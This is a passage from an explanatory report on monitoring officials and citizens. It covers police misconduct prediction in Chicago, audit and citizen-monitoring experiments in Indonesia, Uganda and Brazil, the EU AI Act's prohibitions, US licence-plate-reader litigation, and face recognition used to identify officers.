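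Their data cover 2010 to 2018, with 12,000 to 13,000 officers in each year. For each officer and year, the model used the officer's record of complaints, use of force, arrests, attendance, assignments and experience to estimate the chance of misconduct in the next two years. On-duty misconduct meant a complaint, for example about excessive force, that investigators had upheld. Off-duty misconduct meant any complaint about matters such as domestic violence or drunkenness. Stoddard and colleagues scored every officer with models trained only on other officers, so the scores couldn't simply reproduce outcomes from the training data.

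Given one officer who later committed on-duty misconduct and one who didn't, the model scores the first higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For off-duty misconduct, the figure is 68%.

Among the 1% of officers with the highest on-duty scores, 12.3% (about 15 of 120) had an upheld complaint within two years, 6.7 times the average. Some of the other 105 may have committed misconduct that nobody proved, since investigators uphold only about 3% of on-duty complaints. The model also misses most offenders. The top 5% included just 22% of the officers with on-duty misconduct, because the many officers with ordinary scores together account for most of it.

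The model may only be predicting which officers the department is willing to punish, as MARA apparently did in Brazil. Stoddard and colleagues could test this because investigators began upholding many more complaints from 2017, around the time the city introduced body cameras and reformed its complaints agency. They trained one model on the earlier data and another on the later data, and ran both on the later period. Officers flagged only by the newer model had a misconduct rate of 22.1%, against 6% for those flagged only by the older one and 2.9% for the whole department. The model trained on the older records therefore missed some of the riskiest officers. But officers flagged by both models had the highest rate, 27%, so even the poor data still helped identify risky officers.

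Busy officers may also attract complaints because they make more arrests. After adjustment for activity and assignment, 70% of the officers flagged for on-duty risk were still on the list. The off-duty model flagged Black officers more often than others. Flagged officers of each race later received off-duty complaints at about the same rate, though this doesn't rule out that people complain more readily about Black officers.

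### A simple count of complaints

A department could rank officers without machine learning, by the number of complaints against them in the past two years. In the Chicago data, flagging the top 5% this way caught about a quarter fewer officers with on-duty misconduct than the model did, and about 30% fewer with off-duty misconduct.

Stoddard and colleagues estimate that the count would cost about $500,000 to set up and a machine-learning model up to $5 million. They also estimate that training the 2% of officers ranked highest by the count would save the city $551,000 a year in lawsuits and investigations compared with training officers chosen at random, while using the model would save $638,000. The model's additional savings would take about fifty years to cover an extra cost of $4.5 million. The calculation leaves out the benefit to people whom officers would otherwise have mistreated,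 and several cities could share the cost of one model. Still, the count looks like the better place to start for most departments, and small ones may not have enough officers to train a good model.

Stoddard and colleagues propose giving high-scoring officers training and support, and UChicago Crime Lab (2024) also presented the work as a way to target resources. In one trial, training officers to question their first impression of a situation cut their use of force by 22%. Many officers with high on-duty risk also had high off-duty risk, so some may need help with trauma or alcohol more than further training on arrests. It is still uncertain how well this would work, because the estimated savings depend on the assumption that training reduces misconduct by 20%, and the study didn't test training on the officers its model flagged.

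### Should unproven accusations count?

The inspector general criticised the police for counting arrests that led to no conviction. The misconduct model similarly uses complaints that investigators never upheld. When Stoddard and colleagues removed those complaints, the ability to predict misconduct fell by nearly half. An earlier Chicago study, summarised by the American Economic Association, found that complaints dismissed because the accuser wouldn't sign a sworn statement predicted misconduct just as accurately as the rest.

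There are two good reasons to accept scoring police officers but not residents, though this can look like a double standard. First, police decide whom to arrest, so the department could raise a resident's score itself, whereas most complaints against officers come from outside, and the officer's colleagues or the city investigate them. Second, a high score leads to training for an officer, but it could lead to more police attention and harsher charges for a resident. The second reason no longer applies if a department uses the scores to dismiss officers or refuse promotions. A suspect can also file a false complaint against an honest officer, so an unproven complaint should never be enough for a punishment.

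Police officers are much better placed than residents to insist on such limits because they have unions. People arrested in Chicago had no union to negotiate how long a dropped charge would affect their scores. Stoddard and colleagues cite a review of 178 police union contracts, at least 87 of which restricted the use of an officer's disciplinary history. Some required departments to destroy old records.

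### Looking for disloyalty among US federal staff

A system that monitors officials' work can also be used to monitor their opinions. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Elon Musk led for President Donald Trump, said it was looking for waste, fraud and abuse. But in April 2025 Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* cited two people familiar with the matter, who said Trump appointees had told Environmental Protection Agency managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor staff communications, including Microsoft Teams messages, for language hostile to Trump or Musk.

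Reuters could not confirm that anyone had switched on such a system. The EPA said it was considering AI to improve its administration and denied using it for personnel decisions with DOGE, but didn't directly say whether it was monitoring staff. One manager reportedly told colleagues, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Such a warning could silence people even if the software never ran.

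## Field experiments on auditors and citizens as monitors of officials

Researchers can use a field experiment to test whether a tool has made officials more honest. They choose at random which villages or clinics get extra scrutiny and compare them with the rest. Counts of flags, complaints or repayments can't show whether officials have become more honest, and neither can a fall in spending like the one on deputies' meals after Rosie appeared.

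Most of these experiments predate AI tools, and the citizens in them had invitations, comment forms and report cards. The results are still useful because AI changes only part of the work. Somebody has to notice a suspicious case, prove it and take it to a person who can dismiss, prosecute or vote out the official, and that person then has to act. AI makes noticing much easier, but it doesn't give a prosecutor or a voter any more reason to act. It could therefore reveal a great deal of wrongdoing without any of it being punished.

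### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme, funded by a World Bank loan, gave a typical village about 8,800 dollars, more than its ordinary annual budget. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers.

Government auditors normally visited about 4% of these projects. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, Olken arranged for officials to announce before construction began that auditors would certainly come. The auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

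Thieves don't keep receipts, so Olken had to estimate what each road had really cost. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in the road and measured the layers of material. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about pay. Some sand blows away on any honest project, so the team also built four short test roads from known quantities and measured how much disappeared without any theft. For each village, Olken then calculated

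missing share = log(reported cost) − log(estimated cost)

The missing share is roughly the percentage gap between the cost a village reported and the engineers' estimate. A village that reported 8,000 dollars for a road the engineers priced at 6,500 would have a missing share of about 21%.

The missing share was 27.7% in villages without a promised audit and 19.2% in those with one. Olken calculated the effect in several ways and put it at about eight percentage points, though one method gave only 4.8 points, a result that could have been due to chance. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for them, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce theft. An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468.

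Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly badly kept ledgers, improper tendering and missing receipts. Hardly any of these findings could have led to a conviction. The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimated that only about 6% of the spending went missing in those villages, so heads may have feared voters more than courts.

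Some officials may also have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors didn't check for. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken found some signs that these jobs were favours rather than a way to get reliable workers.

### What villagers checked and what they left alone

Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. The project team had to account for its spending at three public meetings, but usually only 30 to 50 people came, most of them from the village elite. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited, and the village head sends the invitations. In about a third of the villages, Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In another third, they also attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations, collected the answers in sealed boxes and read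 out a summary.

The invitations raised attendance at village meetings by about 40%, and villagers brought up corruption more often. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Villagers agreed on a serious response, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, at only about 3% of meetings.

The average combines very different results for wages and materials. Officials often stole wages by persuading people to work unpaid and then billing the project for their labour. The invitations cut missing wage spending by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing sand, rocks and gravel, which made up most of the cost.

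Olken's explanation is free riding, or leaving others to do work that benefits everyone. A labourer who exposes stolen wages may get his own money back, but a villager who spends an evening checking gravel deliveries gets only the same slightly better road as every neighbour who stayed at home. A lack of information doesn't explain the difference, because villagers seemed, if anything, to know more about theft of materials than about theft of wages. The invitations also protected wages less where more of the workers came from other villages and couldn't attend the meetings, though Olken regards this evidence as speculative.

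The other obstacle was capture by local elites, who can take over a process meant to check them. Olken's team sent some comment forms home with schoolchildren and gave others to neighbourhood heads to pass on. Missing spending fell by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points where the forms went through schools, and not at all where they went through the heads. Villagers who got their forms from the heads also rated the project more highly, although more money was missing in their villages. The heads had probably given the forms to people who already supported the project.

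Olken concluded that professional auditors may work much better for projects like roads. But Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in another paper called *Monitoring Corruption* and found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without a promised audit, and none in villages with one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor a project when they expect an auditor to do it.

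If they are right, Olken's average understates the effect of citizen monitoring, because auditors normally visit only one village in 25. But researchers who reanalyze old data can often find some subgroup in which a treatment worked, so a new experiment would be a better test.

### Clinics in Uganda

Experiments in Uganda tested whether citizens can improve health care by putting pressure on local staff. A nurse who collects a salary without coming to work is doing something close to corruption, though not all poor care is corrupt.

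*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson 2007) describes an experiment in 50 communities. The researchers told some of the communities how their clinic compared with other providers and with government standards, and helped residents monitor it. The study, published in 2009, reported heavier infants, more vaccinations and fewer deaths among children under five in those communities.

Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, copied the design as closely as they could on a larger scale, comparing 187 health centres and following 7,288 households. Facilitators gave residents and staff a report card on the local centre, met each group separately, and then brought them together to agree on what each side would do. The facilitators returned every six months to check on progress.

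After 20 months, care and patient satisfaction had improved slightly, by about 0.07 and 0.08 standard deviations. That would move an average patient from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Raffler and colleagues found no effect on child deaths, other health measures or how often people used the centres. Residents also didn't monitor the staff more, so the staff probably improved because they had seen the report cards or felt watched, not because patients put pressure on them.

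The gap between the two studies has several possible explanations. *Bottom-up Accountability in Uganda*, a review of the larger trial, notes that the first one tested its method in only 25 facilities. With so few, a modest effect is hard to tell from chance, and any effect large enough to detect is likely to be exaggerated. The review also questions how Raffler and colleagues measured monitoring. One of their measures was attendance at village meetings, which 89% of households already reported before the trial, so it had little room to rise.

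Raffler and colleagues suspect the main reason is that Uganda had become healthier in the decade between the trials. In the poorest areas, where the most children had been dying, their own programme did reduce child deaths. They compared six similar health projects and found that the effects were generally larger where conditions had been worse at the start. Six projects is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because simple improvements can save more lives where care is very bad.

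Ugandan patients also had little power over anybody who could discipline the staff. Raffler and colleagues calculated that sub-county councillors won their elections by an average of 52 percentage points, and a councillor with that margin has little reason to worry about complaints from a clinic's patients.

### Voters who hear about an audit

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It published the findings and sent them to the media, so voters could use them to punish officials at the polls. Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared municipalities audited before the 2004 local elections with others audited afterwards. Auditors eventually measured corruption in both groups, but only voters in the first group could read the findings before they voted.

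The audits reduced a sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more in places with a local radio station. In the later journal version, Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities with the same level of reported corruption, which matters because a clean report might help a mayor as much as a bad one hurts.

Voter information doesn't usually have such an effect. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pooled the coordinated Metaketa experiments, which ran in six developing countries, according to William & Mary, where two of the researchers work. The teams had agreed in advance how they would analyse the results, so nobody could pick out the favourable ones later. Overall, the paper found no evidence that typical nonpartisan information campaigns change how people vote.

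Both findings can be true. In Brazil, the news came from federal auditors who had spent weeks in municipal offices, and radio could bring it to a whole town at once. People may be more willing to turn against a mayor when they know their neighbours have heard the same news. This is a guess, but Olken noticed something similar in Java. The comment forms didn't lead villagers to raise corruption more often than invitations alone did, but they made a serious response more likely, perhaps because people could hear that others agreed with them.

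### Software that chooses which towns to audit

Brazil's audit lottery is fair, but it sends many auditors to towns with no serious corruption. *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, 2025) estimates that software could find almost twice as many corrupt towns with the same number of audits. A 2021 working paper by the same researchers gives the details.

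The data cover the budgets of Brazil's municipalities from 2001 to 2012, with 797 items such as taxes, debts and spending on transport. For 1,481 municipalities, the data also show whether auditors found severe irregularities, including fraud, favouritism and inflated invoices. Auditors found them in 42% of these municipalities at the first audit.

The program learned from these cases by building decision trees. A tree might split towns by whether they spent more than a certain amount on transport, then by whether their debts were above some level, and so on until it reached a prediction. The program built each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the finished model combined about 71 trees on average into a single probability of corruption.

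The researchers tested the model on audits that it hadn't seen. It was right in 72% of cases, while always guessing "not corrupt" would have been right in 58%. Given one corrupt and one clean case, it ranked the corrupt one higher about 78% of the time. It did about as well when the researchers kept all of a town's yearly budgets in either the training data or the test data, which suggests that it hadn't simply learned to recognise particular towns.

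These training data are better than those behind MARA, the program that learned from dismissals of Brazilian officials, because the lottery, rather than investigators, chose which towns to audit. The records still depend on what the auditors managed to find.

In an average year, the lottery led to about 203 audits, which found 95 corrupt municipalities. Ash and colleagues estimated that auditing the 203 municipalities with the highest predicted risk would find about 170. Finding 95 would take only about 111 audits.

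The software would also have changed which parties' mayors the auditors visited. Even if the predictions were fair, parties with more audits would probably complain of persecution. Ash and colleagues therefore tested a version that ranked towns within each party and audited the same share of each party's towns. About 84% of its audits found corruption, compared with 86% for the original version.

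The estimate compares the software with random selection, but a real government would probably have other options. Experienced auditors could pick suspicious towns themselves, and nobody knows how many more the software would find. Brazil began choosing some towns by a risk score in 2016. The estimate also covers only one round of audits, and mayors could later learn which budget items attract attention and move the theft elsewhere. Ash and colleagues suggest continuing some random audits, which would keep low-risk towns under threat of an audit and give the program data on new methods of theft.

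They also used the model to follow towns after an audit. Where auditors had found corruption, the predicted risk fell by nearly half, and where they had found none it didn't change. The effect was stronger in towns where the mayor had won narrowly, which fits Olken's finding about village heads who faced re-election. But the model uses only budget data, so the predicted risk would also fall if a mayor had learned to hide theft better.

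### When finding the case isn't the problem

Better targeting of audits is valuable in Brazil because auditors reach fewer than 4% of municipalities a year. It would have helped much less in the Indonesian villages, where auditors found irregularities almost everywhere but could seldom prove theft.

Software that reads official records might have missed the theft. Olken found that the villages reported almost exactly the right prices for sand, rocks, gravel and labour but cheated on quantities, for example by claiming more gravel than they had used. A program that looked for unusual prices, as Rosie does with meals, would have found nothing. Somebody had to dig up the road to check how much material was in it.

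AI could also save researchers a great deal of reading after audits are done. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) used software to score the severity of corruption from the text of Brazil's audit reports. In the cases where human readers agreed most with each other, the software's scores explained 71% to 73% of the variation in theirs. The method still depends on auditors visiting the towns to produce the reports.

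*A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) describes Kapak, a university project in Ecuador that continuously copies public procurement records and calculates risk indicators from them. The copies also make it harder to change a suspicious record unnoticed. Kapak is not a trial of whether officials steal less when they are monitored.

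Software can also reduce the free-rider problem, because one person's program can check every contract in a country even if nobody else takes part. But somebody still has to maintain the program, as Rosie's breakdowns showed.

In *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, Buntaine and Daniels describe how citizens and public institutions could make up for each other's weaknesses, because citizens experience bad service themselves and institutions can credibly punish the people responsible. They note that several studies found limited results when citizens took their findings only to low-level officials. Dozorro's activists in Ukraine already send their findings to auditors and the police, with modest success.

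Researchers could test the value of this last step with existing tools. They could publish a few hundred checked flags from a program like Rosie and send a random half of them to an auditor who has agreed to investigate each one. If officials in the audited half repaid much more money, the program had mainly lacked someone with the power to act. If they repaid no more than officials in the other half, either the flags were weak or the auditor was ineffective.

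## The rules for watching citizens and for watching officials

An auditor, a police officer or a volunteer can act on an AI system's flag only if someone was legally allowed to collect the data behind it. Few laws on data collection mention who is watching whom. Some restrict only the police, while others restrict everyone, including people who want to check on the police.

### What the EU's AI Act forbids

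Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since 2 February 2025, including some kinds of crime prediction, some face databases and most live face identification by police. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the text.

The ban on crime prediction covers AI that estimates a person's risk of committing an offence solely from a profile or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human judgement about a person's involvement in a crime, if that judgement already rests on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The ban also does not cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

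Chicago's list of likely shooters and victims could well have broken this rule in Europe. The police could have argued that an arrest is a verifiable fact, but an old drug arrest isn't directly linked to a shooting that hasn't happened. The rule is less restrictive for tools that examine officials and their suppliers. An agency may score the companies that bid for its contracts. It might also defend a copy of Brazil's MARA on the grounds that the program predicts administrative offences rather than criminal ones, although that defence would be awkward for a program trained to pick out "corrupt" officials. Rosie wouldn't break the rule, because it judges expense claims and doesn't predict what a politician will do.

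No government, company or citizen may use AI to build or expand a face database by untargeted scraping, which means copying faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. A person who posts a selfie has not agreed to this. European data-protection authorities had already fined Clearview AI, an American company with a huge database of scraped faces, between 2022 and 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that European Commission guidelines allow targeted scraping, such as a search for pictures of one particular criminal. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the ban differently.

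Live face identification in public places is the only one of these practices that the Act bans for law enforcement alone. Other people who try it still face the EU's general data-protection law, which has its own strict rules on biometric data. Police may use live identification when it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
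- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life
- finding a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, a member state must first pass a law that permits it, and may choose not to. The police must assess the effect on people's rights and register the system. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start first and ask within 24 hours, but if approval is refused, they must stop and delete everything. No decision that harms a person legally may be based on the software's output alone.

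The European ban might not stop an app like Mobile Fortify, though. According to the recitals, the Act's explanatory preamble, police and immigration officers should still be able to check the identity of a person in front of them. If the person refuses to give a name or can't prove it, officers may search their databases without the advance approval. The boy in Chicago who had no identity card is close to the case the recital describes. National law would determine whether officers could have stopped him at all.

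Most uses allowed by an exception to a ban count as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and also added new prohibitions. For now, European police forces must obey the bans but can run many of the permitted systems without the high-risk safeguards.

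### Do American police need a warrant for plate data?

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5. Police use of licence-plate databases depends mostly on state laws and on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Judges disagree about whether looking up a car's past movements counts as a "search". If it does, police will normally need a warrant, which is a judge's permission based on evidence.

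| Case | What the court did | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt v. City of Norfolk, federal | Ruled for the city in January 2026 | Appeal before the Fourth Circuit |
| SIREN v. San Jose, state | Dismissed the case in October 2026 | Plaintiffs are appealing |
| Tan v. City of San Jose, federal | No final ruling | Continuing since April 2026 |
| Criminal case in Oklahoma, federal | Excluded plate evidence in October 2026 | Flock expects an appeal |
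| Criminal case in Alabama, federal | Allowed plate evidence in November 2026 | None reported |

Two drivers in Norfolk, Virginia, sued over the city's network of more than 170 cameras, according to their lawyers' press release, Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk’s License Plate Reader* (2026). The cameras had photographed one plaintiff's car 475 times in four and a half months. The judge upheld the network, answering "not today" to the question of whether it had gone too far, the local broadcaster WHRO (2026) reported. Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* explains the judge's reasoning, which was that the cameras don't capture the whole of a person's movements. The Policing Project, a research centre, filed the brief in April 2026 to persuade the appeals court otherwise.

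In June the Supreme Court gave the plaintiffs a new argument. It held in Chatrie v. United States that police had conducted a search when they obtained phone-location data to find everyone near a crime scene. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* argues that the ruling makes lawsuits against plate readers newly promising, though the foundation is a law firm that litigates against government power and so has reason to be hopeful. The Norfolk judge ruled before Chatrie, and the appeals court will have to consider the Supreme Court's decision, as WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) points out. No decision from the appeals court had appeared by early December.

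Two federal judges reached opposite conclusions that autumn about police searches of Flock's camera records. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes an Oklahoma deputy who looked up a car on the highway, apparently only because it had a California plate. One request returned a month of records with more than fifty sightings in several states. Judge Sara Hill called the cameras "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and excluded the evidence. In Alabama, Judge Bill Lewis found this reasoning unpersuasive. He wrote that the database only provides "a snapshot" of a car on a public road, and that he couldn't rule on what Flock might be able to do in the future.

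Lewis's description fits a single photograph much better than a search result. One picture shows that a car passed a junction on Tuesday, but fifty may show where the driver sleeps, worships or sees a doctor. If the number of sightings matters, about 105 photographs a month give the Norfolk plaintiff a strong case. However, those pictures all came from one city. The Norfolk lawsuit also challenges the whole programme, while the Oklahoma ruling concerned one search with hardly any justification.

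In San Jose, California, the state judge also refused to give weight to the number of cameras. Two groups that advocate for immigrants and Muslims had argued that the city's network of about 500 cameras was far more invasive than an ordinary camera. The judge relied on a 2024 decision that let prosecutors use streetlight video in a murder case, according to AP News' *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (2026). The city attorney said the system gathers only what anybody can already see from the street. This is true of each camera, but to match the network, the city would have to post people at about 500 spots day and night to write down every plate.

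The plaintiffs' lawyers, Nishar and Crocker (2026), objected in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that the judge had ignored Supreme Court rulings on combining data about a person over time. Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs were appealing by late November. The separate federal case is a proposed class action on behalf of all San Jose residents whose cars the cameras photographed after 15 April 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose*.

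The legal scholar Tokson (2026) argued in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state cases suggest the cameras are unconstitutional. He also counted more than 80 cities that had cancelled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts. The Alabama ruling came two weeks after his article, and Flock says the weight of legal authority favours the police. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, is considering the same question in a case described in *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026). If the appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court may have to decide.

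### What a warrant would change

The Institute for Justice, which represents the Norfolk drivers, argues that auditing search logs catches some offenders only after the harm is done. In *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026), it presents warrants as the only real remedy. A warrant requirement would certainly have hindered the Braselton police chief, who would have had to repeatedly persuade a judge that his former girlfriend was involved in a crime he had made up. It might have made less difference in the Texas abortion case, where deputies had opened an official investigation and could have asked a local judge for a warrant.

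The EFF found that officers in San Jose and elsewhere in California searched the city's database 3,965,519 times in about a year, or more than 10,000 times a day. No court could review that many requests, so police would have to give up most of these searches. They could keep the urgent ones, since American law already lets police act without a warrant in emergencies such as kidnappings. Whether losing the rest would matter depends on how many routine searches solve a crime, and nobody has published a good estimate.

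In March 2026, San Jose's council cut the time the city keeps license plate data from one year to 30 days, without a court order. The police chief later disclosed that the department had fired an officer in April for allegedly sharing location data with a cousin. Keeping data for less time limits how far back a dishonest officer can look, but it wouldn't stop one who searches every day.

### State laws on plate data

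California has had a law on license plate readers, SB 34, for about a decade. In July 2026 a San Diego appeals court ruled in a lawsuit against a private plate-reader company that collecting the data is not in itself harm (California Courts Newsroom, *San Diego appeals court finds license plate data collection alone not harm*, 2026). In September the ACLU and the EFF asked the state's highest court to review the case, arguing that mass collection is the harm the law was meant to prevent (King, *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*, 2026). The appeals court's test would be hard for many drivers to meet, because someone who doesn't know who looked up her car can't show how the search harmed her.

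Oklahoma's law is much narrower as written. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' 2024 presentation *Surveillance Cameras & Warrantless Searches*, it restricts the collection of plate data to enforcing compulsory car insurance, unless another law permits more. State police need a warrant, subpoena or court order to get the turnpike authority's plate records. These limits did not stop the deputy who pulled up a month of sightings from a far larger commercial database.

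In Illinois, the secretary of state ordered Flock to end the federal border agency's illegal access to the state's plate data, as Gibbons-Shapiro recounts. Other states, including Georgia, make misuse of plate readers a crime. These laws protect drivers from an officer with a bad motive or an agency without authority, but they do much less about lawful searches of everybody.

### Filming, naming and masks

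In the United States, several federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers filming police officers who are working in public. In 2011 one of these courts, in Boston, ruled for a man whom police had arrested after he filmed them making an arrest on his phone. People who film may not obstruct the officers. The Supreme Court has not settled the question for the whole country.

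Filming an officer, which people have a right to do, gives them a picture, though, and not a name. Using face recognition to find the name was legal under US law when Ng wrote about ICE List in 2025. That June, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act, which would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with the intent to obstruct a criminal investigation. If Congress hasn't passed the bill when its term ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and would have to be introduced again.

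Much would depend on how courts read "intent". A newspaper that names an agent after a fatal shooting is trying to inform its readers, so it should be safe. The founder of ICE List says he wants accountability, but a prosecutor could point to his calls for businesses to refuse service to agents. The bill wouldn't have helped the gun-shop owner or the publisher in the Minneapolis case, because neither was a federal officer.

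Blackburn opposes the public's use of face recognition on immigration agents but supports its use by police, her spokesperson told Ng. However, she questioned the tax authority's use of face recognition in 2022 and has criticised China's surveillance. An aide to Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said Peters had serious concerns about the technology's reliability and safety, whether police or outside groups use it. Peters co-sponsored the VISIBLE Act, which would require immigration officers to identify themselves clearly.

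Some states have tried to ban the masks. California passed a law in September 2025 that forbade most law-enforcement officers to cover their faces on duty. In February 2026 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing it against federal agents, because it exempted California's state police and so treated the federal government worse. A state ban on masks for federal agents is therefore more likely to survive in court if it also covers the state's own officers.

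### How privacy law closed a public register

European law offers the clearest example of a privacy ruling that took a tool away from citizens. A 2018 directive against money laundering required EU countries to give the public access to registers of who really owns or controls companies. Reporters could use these registers to find out whether a firm that had won a public contract belonged to a minister's brother.

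On 22 November 2022, in cases from Luxembourg, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement to open the data to everyone. It held that this seriously interfered with owners' rights to privacy and data protection and went beyond what was strictly necessary. The objection had some force, because the registers covered owners of small bakeries as well as shell companies, and anyone could collect the data for any purpose. The Court accepted that journalists and civic groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in access.

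A directive adopted in 2024 restores part of what the ruling removed by giving such people a right of access. EU countries had to put those rules into national law by 10 July 2026. A reporter who already suspects a firm can look it up, but software needs bulk data to find unsuspected links, because it compares every contractor with the relatives of every official. The ruling protected private owners from the public, but because government investigators never lost their access, it left the state as the only body able to see everything.

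### Rules set by suppliers

Companies that sell AI also decide who may use it. In 2019 the International Biometrics + Identity Association, a trade group, published ethical standards under which face recognition suppliers should not collect people's biometric data without their knowledge and consent. ICE List's founder told Ng that the standards don't apply to him because he uses such tools but doesn't supply them. He is right about the wording, but people who find their face in a search engine will hardly care about the distinction.

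OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 went further and bound its customers. They prohibited face-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, live biometric identification in public for law enforcement, and predicting a person's crimes solely from a profile. These bans resemble those in Article 5, but they applied to customers anywhere. A supplier can enforce such rules without a court hearing by closing a customer's account, but only if the customer relies on the supplier's servers. The Los Angeles site that identifies police officers does its matching on the user's device, and US border officials run their matching in a government system.

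### Should one rule bind everyone?

Peters's doubts suggest a single rule on face search for police and the public. Such a rule is easy to defend, because a face search that is too unreliable for police is no more reliable when an activist runs it. It would also have protected the two men wrongly accused after the Minneapolis shooting.

Yet the same rule can affect activists and governments very differently. A European activist who wants to recognise any face in a crowd would have to scrape the internet, which the AI Act forbids. A government already has passport and visa photographs. The ban still seems right, because a database of everyone's face would help a stalker as much as a campaigner. It also restricts people who watch officials less than it first appears. A collection limited to one police force targets a particular group, so it probably falls outside the ban, though data-protection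 law could still forbid it. Scraping isn't always necessary either, since the Los Angeles portraits came from the city itself.

The opposite position is that people who hold public power should have less privacy. The law already accepts this in part, through the right to film police and Brazil's publication of its deputies' expenses. The argument is strongest for what officials do with their power and weakest for their home addresses and families. It is also weak for people with little power, such as the support staff in the leaked list of immigration employees. It can't settle the dispute over company registers by itself, because most company owners have never held office. Some access to the registers is justified because a few owners may be hiding money for somebody who has.

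Neither position supports Blackburn's combination, which gives the stronger party the tool and denies it to the weaker one. The best argument for it is that police are accountable to supervisors and courts, while anonymous users aren't accountable to anyone. That would be more convincing if agents had to wear visible identification. A badge number on a uniform lets a citizen complain about the right officer without a face search and without learning where the officer lives. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested to Ng that, instead of making it a crime to name officers, anyone should be able to have their personal information removed from the internet. This would protect both an officer's family and a wrongly accused shop owner.

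## How the direction of scrutiny changes the risk of misuse

Even under one set of rules, a police officer would have handcuffs and a volunteer would have a website. People have misused tools in every direction, but in different ways, and for some combinations nobody has documented a case:

| Kind of misuse | Government over citizens | Government over its officials | Citizens over officials |
|---|---|---|---|
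| Private abuse by insiders | A Georgia police chief searched about 600 times for the cars of his ex-girlfriend and her daughter | No documented case | No documented case, though the ACLU fears that abusive partners will use released search logs |
| Political targeting | Police ran plate searches related to the "No Kings" rallies | An app in Chongqing rates Party committees partly on ideology, but there is no known purge | ICE List included a man with no listed link to any agency as a "Propagandist; Agitator" |
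| Harm from a false match | A Tennessee woman spent nearly six months in jail | No documented case, and no published count of officials whom Zero Trust wrongly flagged | Strangers threatened a Missouri gun-shop owner |
| Harassment | An agent in Maine told a woman observing ICE that she was now a domestic terrorist in its database | Unconfirmed report that DOGE scanned staff messages for hostility to Trump | ICE's acting director described protests outside his home, with no known link to a tool |
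| Function creep | Software for checking travellers now identifies people on city streets | Zero Trust combined more than 150 databases and examined officials' relatives and friends | Portraits that Los Angeles released to a journalist ended up behind a face-search site |
| Disabling the tool to protect the guilty | No documented case | Three local governments in Hunan shut down Zero Trust, for disputed reasons | Flock, citing public safety, pressed the companies hosting a site that had exposed officers' searches |

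An empty cell is weak evidence of safety, partly because few people have looked for officials whom their own government's software wrongly flagged. Bottom-up tools also have far fewer users. Flock has 140,000 active users, so police would account for far more incidents than ICE List's volunteers even if officers and volunteers were equally likely to misbehave.

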